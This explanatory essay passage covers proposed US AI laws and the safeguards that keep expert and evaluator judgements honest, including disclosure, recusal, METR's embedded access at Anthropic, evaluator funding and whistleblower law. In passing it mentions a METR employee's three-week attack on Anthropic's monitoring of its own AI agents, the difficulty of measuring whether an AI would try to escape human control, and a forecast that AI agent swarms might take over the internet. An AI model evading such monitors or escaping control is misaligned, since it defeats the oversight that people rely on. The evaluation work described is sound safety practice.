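The last row shows how quickly the politics changed. In July the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill. Hashim and colleagues called the disappearance of such clauses a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

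MONITOR is close to the licensing system that Altman requested in 2023 and called disastrous in 2025. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current practice.

Amodei goes further than FRONTIER and MONITOR on controlling the pace of AI development. He wants a qualified agency to set capability levels that a model may not pass without specified safety measures, and to block models that lack those measures even when no disaster is imminent. His company's October draft allowed a halt only for an imminent risk. SAFE is closest to his proposal, since it would let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research.

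SAFE would impose stricter liability than Amodei proposes, holding developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Amodei wants companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. Under his rule, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI had been careless. Under SAFE, it might only have to show that OpenAI's agents had acted against it. How Anthropic lobbies on that clause will be a useful test, because the clause would bind the company more tightly than its own proposal.

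Critics disagree about whether the principles are too weak or too strong. Casar replied to Amodei, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", and repeated his call for a ban, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts that the first two would be effective, since a company could satisfy the law with a risk report that revealed little.

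Hot Air objects that the rules would bind only American companies, while Chinese developers release strong models nearly every month. Amodei's answer is to combine domestic rules with tighter chip controls, an end to China's remote use of foreign data centres and better protection against theft, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Those measures might keep the American lead wide enough to allow a delay, but they would not make Chinese models safer.

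Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, who teaches public affairs at Columbia University, said the administration would veto anything they passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans had seen the consequences of inaction and might cooperate.

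Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost at once, but most of the bill's other measures would start 18 months after it became law. Even if Congress passed it quickly, in March 2027, and the President signed it, those measures would not begin until September 2028. That would be late by the estimate Amodei gave in September 2026, when he wrote that a swarm of AI agents capable of taking over the internet might be 6 to 12 months away.

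## Safeguards for expert opinion and where they fail

All three bills before Congress would have outsiders judge AI companies' models. Lawmakers would then have to trust those judges, who have friends, employers and funders of their own. Other fields faced this problem long before AI did. Medical journals make authors declare their interests, drug regulators stop some advisers from voting, and auditors may not own shares in the firms they audit. Many countries also protect employees who report danger. People in AI have copied all of these safeguards, usually in a weaker form.

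### Disclosure

Many medical journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which asks each author to say who paid for the work and to list other relevant ties from the past 36 months, such as consulting fees, shares and patents. Past ties matter because someone who finished a consulting job last month may hope for another. PNAS, a general science journal, asks for ties from the past 48 months, as Bak-Coleman (2026) notes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*.

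Declaring a financial tie rarely stops a paper from being published. Under MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy*, university officials use the disclosure to decide whether the researcher must give up the interest or it can be managed while the research continues. No official makes this judgment for someone who reads a researcher's quote in a newspaper.

Since 2020, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has required accepted papers to disclose their funders and competing interests. AI conferences also bar reviewers from judging papers by recent colleagues. That rule keeps reviewers from favoring colleagues, but it doesn't address authors whose employers would gain from the result. Most warnings and reassurances about AI have appeared in essays, posts and interviews, where conference rules don't apply.

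Disclosure can even make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had students guess the value of the coins in a series of jars. Half the students, the estimators, saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate guesses. The other half, the advisers, could examine each jar closely before suggesting a value to an estimator. Some advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, and the rest earned more when it was high. The researchers told only some of the estimators about this conflict of interest.

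| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Estimator's average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| Paid for high guesses, estimator not told | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| Paid for high guesses, estimator told | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, guessing $6.02 below the suggestion on average, compared with $3.35 for those who didn't know. But advisers raised their suggestions by $4.00 when they knew the estimator had been told, which more than cancelled the extra caution. Cain and colleagues thought advisers were exaggerating to make up for the expected discount and felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned. They found the same pattern in 2011 with advice on house prices.

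Other studies of disclosure have found milder or better effects. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) state their result in their title, *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps*. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. When they had to disclose it, many avoided the conflict and gave better advice.

The head of a frontier AI company can't easily avoid a conflict of interest, because the shares come with the job. A professor can refuse a consulting contract, and an evaluator can wait until an evaluation is over to discuss a job with the company. So mandatory disclosure probably does the most good among academics and evaluators, who can more easily avoid such conflicts.

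Disclosure also depends on readers using it, and even expert readers may not. Leslie John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) ran a trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* with 1,480 submitted manuscripts. Reviewers who saw the authors' declared interests rated the papers much as other reviewers did. The estimators who knew about the conflict could at least tell that the advice was too high, but readers can't tell from a scientist's shares in an AI company whether a warning is overstated or understated.

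It also matters who discloses a conflict of interest. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after hearing about a conflict but felt more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when a third party disclosed the conflict. By that logic, a journalist who prints the speaker's shareholding beside the quote helps readers more than a speaker who mentions it.

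### Recusal and balanced panels

A committee can go further and stop conflicted members from voting. In February 2005, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration voted on two painkillers linked to heart problems, 17 to 13 to keep Bextra on sale and 17 to 15 to let Vioxx return. The New York Times then found that ten of the 32 advisers had recently worked as consultants for the makers of such drugs. Those ten had voted 9 to 1 in favour of each drug. Without them, the panel would have rejected Bextra by 12 to 8 and Vioxx by 14 to 8.

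The votes don't prove that consulting fees changed anyone's mind, since drug companies may hire doctors who already like their products. Recusal would have protected the decision either way. The American heart associations that write treatment guidelines now let members with relevant ties join the discussion but not vote on recommendations those ties affect. Bak-Coleman reports that the associations also count ties to makers of competing products.

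Recusal excludes more of the relevant expertise in AI than in medicine. A cardiology panel can find plenty of heart specialists with no tie to a particular drug company, but nearly everyone who has worked with unreleased frontier models is a current or former employee of the companies that develop them, and many own shares. International panels on AI therefore rely mostly on balanced membership.

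About 30 governments and several international bodies nominate the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. The experts who write the report have full discretion over its content, so governments can advise on it but can't veto it. This protects the report better from political pressure than from commercial interests, because a government that wants to protect its own AI companies can nominate a panel member who shares that aim.

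The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and may not work for the UN. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. This stops one company from dominating the panel but doesn't limit the industry's total share of seats. Four frontier companies could each have two members, filling a fifth of the seats.

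The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, counts a financial stake as a conflict of interest, but not a strongly held opinion from which the expert gains nothing. It handles opinions by mixing authors who disagree. The same approach would help in AI. A panel could seat people who think AI is likely to cause human extinction beside people who think the idea is absurd, and apply conflict-of-interest rules to members of either camp who own shares in AI companies.

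### Evaluators inside the companies

Disclosure and recusal govern what experts say but don't let anyone check it, a problem that independent evaluators address. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models stayed off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

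What evaluators may publish depends on their level of access:

- At the first level, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, is at this level.
- At the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions.
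- At the third, where METR is, they have employee-like access and similar rights to publish. They can object publicly to a redaction without revealing what it hides.

These terms are better than those the companies first wanted. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research, written under an earlier, separate agreement, shows that redaction can still remove key evidence. Anthropic blacked out that evidence, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than it should, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's team also disagreed internally about that judgement, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

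Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, accepting that this made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is that the details would help rivals. This is plausible, but a company could use the same reason to hide almost anything important about its progress.

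Writing in a personal capacity, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse", because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI would try to escape human control. Without agreed standards like those accountants use, evaluators have to decide what would count as safe, and other scientists can't test that decision unless they see the evidence.

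### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the company's own criteria for independence, including that evaluators "shouldn't hold equity in the company they're evaluating" or depend on it financially or operationally.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. The American Conservative wrote that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years, but Tom's Guide reported that each company expects to invest at least that much in AI safety, which is different from a fee.

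Accenture's revenue is about $70 billion a year, so it could survive losing Anthropic's business and passes a test of financial independence. It fails the stricter test that a group of evaluators proposed in an open letter, which would rule out anyone with other significant business with the company being evaluated. The stricter test seems better here, because a firm that hopes to sell more of a client's product has a reason to judge that client leniently even when it doesn't need the money.

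Evaluators disagree about whether to take any money from AI companies. METR refuses cash. Apollo Research, a British evaluator, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should get fair pay for their work, as in other established industries. If evaluators are never paid, only organisations with rich donors can do the work, and those donors have their own opinions about AI.

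Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, suggests that companies and governments pay into a common fund, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Siegel-Singh compares the present system to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the agency that would give them the highest rating.

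A field experiment supports her. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where each plant normally chose and paid its own pollution auditor. The auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants polluted less.

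Because the researchers changed several things at once, the result doesn't show that the common fund would work alone. Officials could also measure a chimney again, which nobody can do with a forecast of catastrophe. But evaluators also make narrower claims, such as whether a company kept its promised 14-day wait, and another evaluator with the same access could recheck those.

### METR's ties to Anthropic

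When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, he named METR as an example of the evaluators he wanted. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, the Substack author Kevin Bass claimed within days that Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help to fund foundations that support METR, and that METR then gives Anthropic curiously positive reviews. Protos did not verify the claim.

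Moskovitz replied that the shares are "entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, who runs the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), wrote that the shares had not gone to his organisation. Forbes estimated that the donated stake was at most 0.8% of Anthropic, which would have been worth about $10 billion at the close of the first day's trading. So Moskovitz's charitable giving grows with Anthropic's share price.

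Some money from the grant-maker has reached METR, mostly by indirect routes. Open Philanthropy gave about $1.5 million in 2022 to the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team. Gyges (2026) reports in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR more recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges thinks the grant-maker probably expected the money to end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

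METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its many listed supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences. It doesn't name Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, but the list ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds whose donors it doesn't identify. The American Conservative's claim that Open Philanthropy partly funds METR is fair about METR's origins, but the evidence that this funding continues is indirect.

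METR takes large amounts of free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell use of their models. Gyges points out that tokens are the companies' main product and that METR's supply is worth millions of dollars. METR says it uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. It needs some access to test the models, but free tokens for its other work are closer to a gift, and it could pay for those out of the $71 million it raised in six months.

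METR has disclosed some of its personal ties to the industry, writing that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* reports that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and that Joe Benton had just joined METR from Anthropic.

Holden Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei, which critics often cite, connects Anthropic to an early funder, not to anyone at METR. METR's clearest family tie is to OpenAI, which it also evaluates, because Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board. *Editorial standards and ethics*, the policy of the AI news publication Transformer, bars reporters whose spouses work for an AI company from covering that company directly. The same rule at METR would keep Cotra out of its reviews of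 OpenAI.

Bak-Coleman found that one of the evaluators who assessed Anthropic before its share sale was in talks with the company about a job. METR disclosed the talks in its report. But the report follows a standard called AEF-1, from an association of evaluators. The standard's checklist covers only whether staff "simultaneously work for" the company, so the answer was "No". A question like the one medical journals use, about job offers and ties over the previous three or four years, would have covered the talks.

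METR's published work is the best evidence against the charge that it flatters Anthropic. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR objected that the company had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it, and six months later METR found that this speedup was happening.

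METR also lists a March test in which one of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. After the November report, Cotra went further and said that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, as Mowshowitz recorded in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Cotra said this days before Anthropic sold its shares.

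METR is still not independent in the way an accountant has to be. Gyges argues that an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have to withdraw, and adds that Anthropic can dismiss METR. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The main flaw is that a bank can't dismiss its examiners. METR can report credibly on what it is allowed to see, but it can't make Anthropic show it more or change anything.

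### California's laws and the FRONTIER Act

In 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws. One sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which employ evaluators, and the other creates a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether frontier AI companies should have to accept embedded evaluators and what an adequate audit should include.

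Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a legislator behind both laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said they must be careful "because we want them to let us back in". A registry and standards can exclude unqualified evaluators and make conflicts easier to see, but they can't remove that fear while the company decides whom to admit. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that when audits are compulsory, organisations tend to do the minimum the law requires.

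In Congress, the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July would go further by having the Commerce Department license the verification organisations. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue that spend at least $10 billion on AI development over three years would have to hire one, according to the opinion newsletter Amuse on X. The bill includes rules on assessors' conflicts of interest, and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, would check every year whether there were enough assessors and they were independent.

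Licensing gives the government some power over bad assessors, but companies would still choose whom to hire. If many organisations qualified, a company could pick the most agreeable. If very few did, a company that fell out with one would have nowhere else to go, and the assessors would have little reason to improve. There is already a serious shortage of evaluators. METR had about 35 employees in September, Gyges reports, and Barnes has said it struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Having the regulator assign assessors, as in Gujarat, would stop companies from choosing lenient ones, but it would not increase the number of evaluators.

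### Protection for insiders

Evaluators see only what a company shows them, so employees remain the best source of information about the rest. In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, had refused to sign, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman apologised, said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and dropped the condition.

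In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of frontier AI companies, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter calling for "a right to warn". They argued that while governments had little oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. Digital Trends' *AI researchers warn of 'human extinction' threat without further oversight* reports that they asked companies to stop using agreements that ban criticism and to set up an anonymous process for raising concerns with boards and regulators. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public after that process had failed.

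Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred frontier AI companies from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager able to act on it. The largest companies must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection covers only staff whose job involves assessing or managing serious safety risks, and it doesn't extend to telling the public. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining and posted his warning on X, so he would probably have fallen outside the law on both counts.

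SB 53 also forbids contracts that stop those employees from making such reports. It doesn't stop companies from paying people to keep quiet in public, which was the main purpose of OpenAI's old agreement. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill that would cover contractors as well as employees and prevent companies from having anyone sign these rights away. In Europe, whistleblower law has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it sometimes protects people who go to the press.

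Anthropic's listing gives its staff another way to report concerns, because American law protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. Someone who knew that a safety claim in the share filing was false could report it with some protection, but the law would not cover someone who thought the filing was accurate and the company's plans were reckless. The listing also weakens the threat of losing shares, because the company has less power over employees' wealth once they can sell on the open market. Staff at a private company such as OpenAI can usually sell only when the company arranges a sale.

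### Reading an expert's statement

Because every safeguard leaves gaps, readers still have to judge individual statements for themselves. Six questions help, and they work better on a particular claim than on a person's whole reputation:

1. What is the speaker's role, and what could they have seen in it?
2. What do they stand to gain or lose, counting shares, grants, friendships and reputation as well as salary?
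3. Does that stake push towards this claim, against it, or both ways?
4. What does it cost them to say it, if people believe them?
5. What evidence do they give, and can anyone without the same stake check it?
6. Does their conduct fit the claim, especially when acting on it is expensive?

In September, Amodei claimed that AI progress had sped up sharply and that a swarm of agents might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. His role lets him see unreleased models, but his billions of dollars in Anthropic shares give him incentives both for and against making such a claim. Making it did him little harm at the time.

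METR has since confirmed the speed-up from inside the company, so readers can mostly believe that part of Amodei's claim even if they distrust him. He gave no method for his estimate of 6 to 12 months, so it is an informed guess. His conduct is mixed, because he delayed a model by six weeks but kept roughly $800 billion of computing commitments. The sensible response is to act on the speed-up and treat the estimate as a reason for urgency, but not to plan around it.

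Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang called predictions of armageddon irresponsible and was among those who disagreed with Amodei's call to slow down, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* noted. Nvidia supplies chips to the whole industry, so he knows a lot about how fast companies are building, but he has less reason to know how an unreleased model behaves. His main stake, Nvidia's chip sales, gives him a reason to reassure people, and Nvidia's investment in Anthropic does little to change that. He risks almost nothing by saying that the fears are exaggerated.

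Huang was right that nobody can yet verify Coxon's forecast, but this doesn't show that the danger is small. Huang acts more consistently with his words than Amodei does, since he sells chips as fast as he can and says there is no reason to stop. That suggests he is sincere, but it doesn't make him right, and his reassurance should barely change a reader's estimate of the danger. It would be more informative if he named something that AI agents will not manage to do by the end of 2027, so that people could check his prediction.
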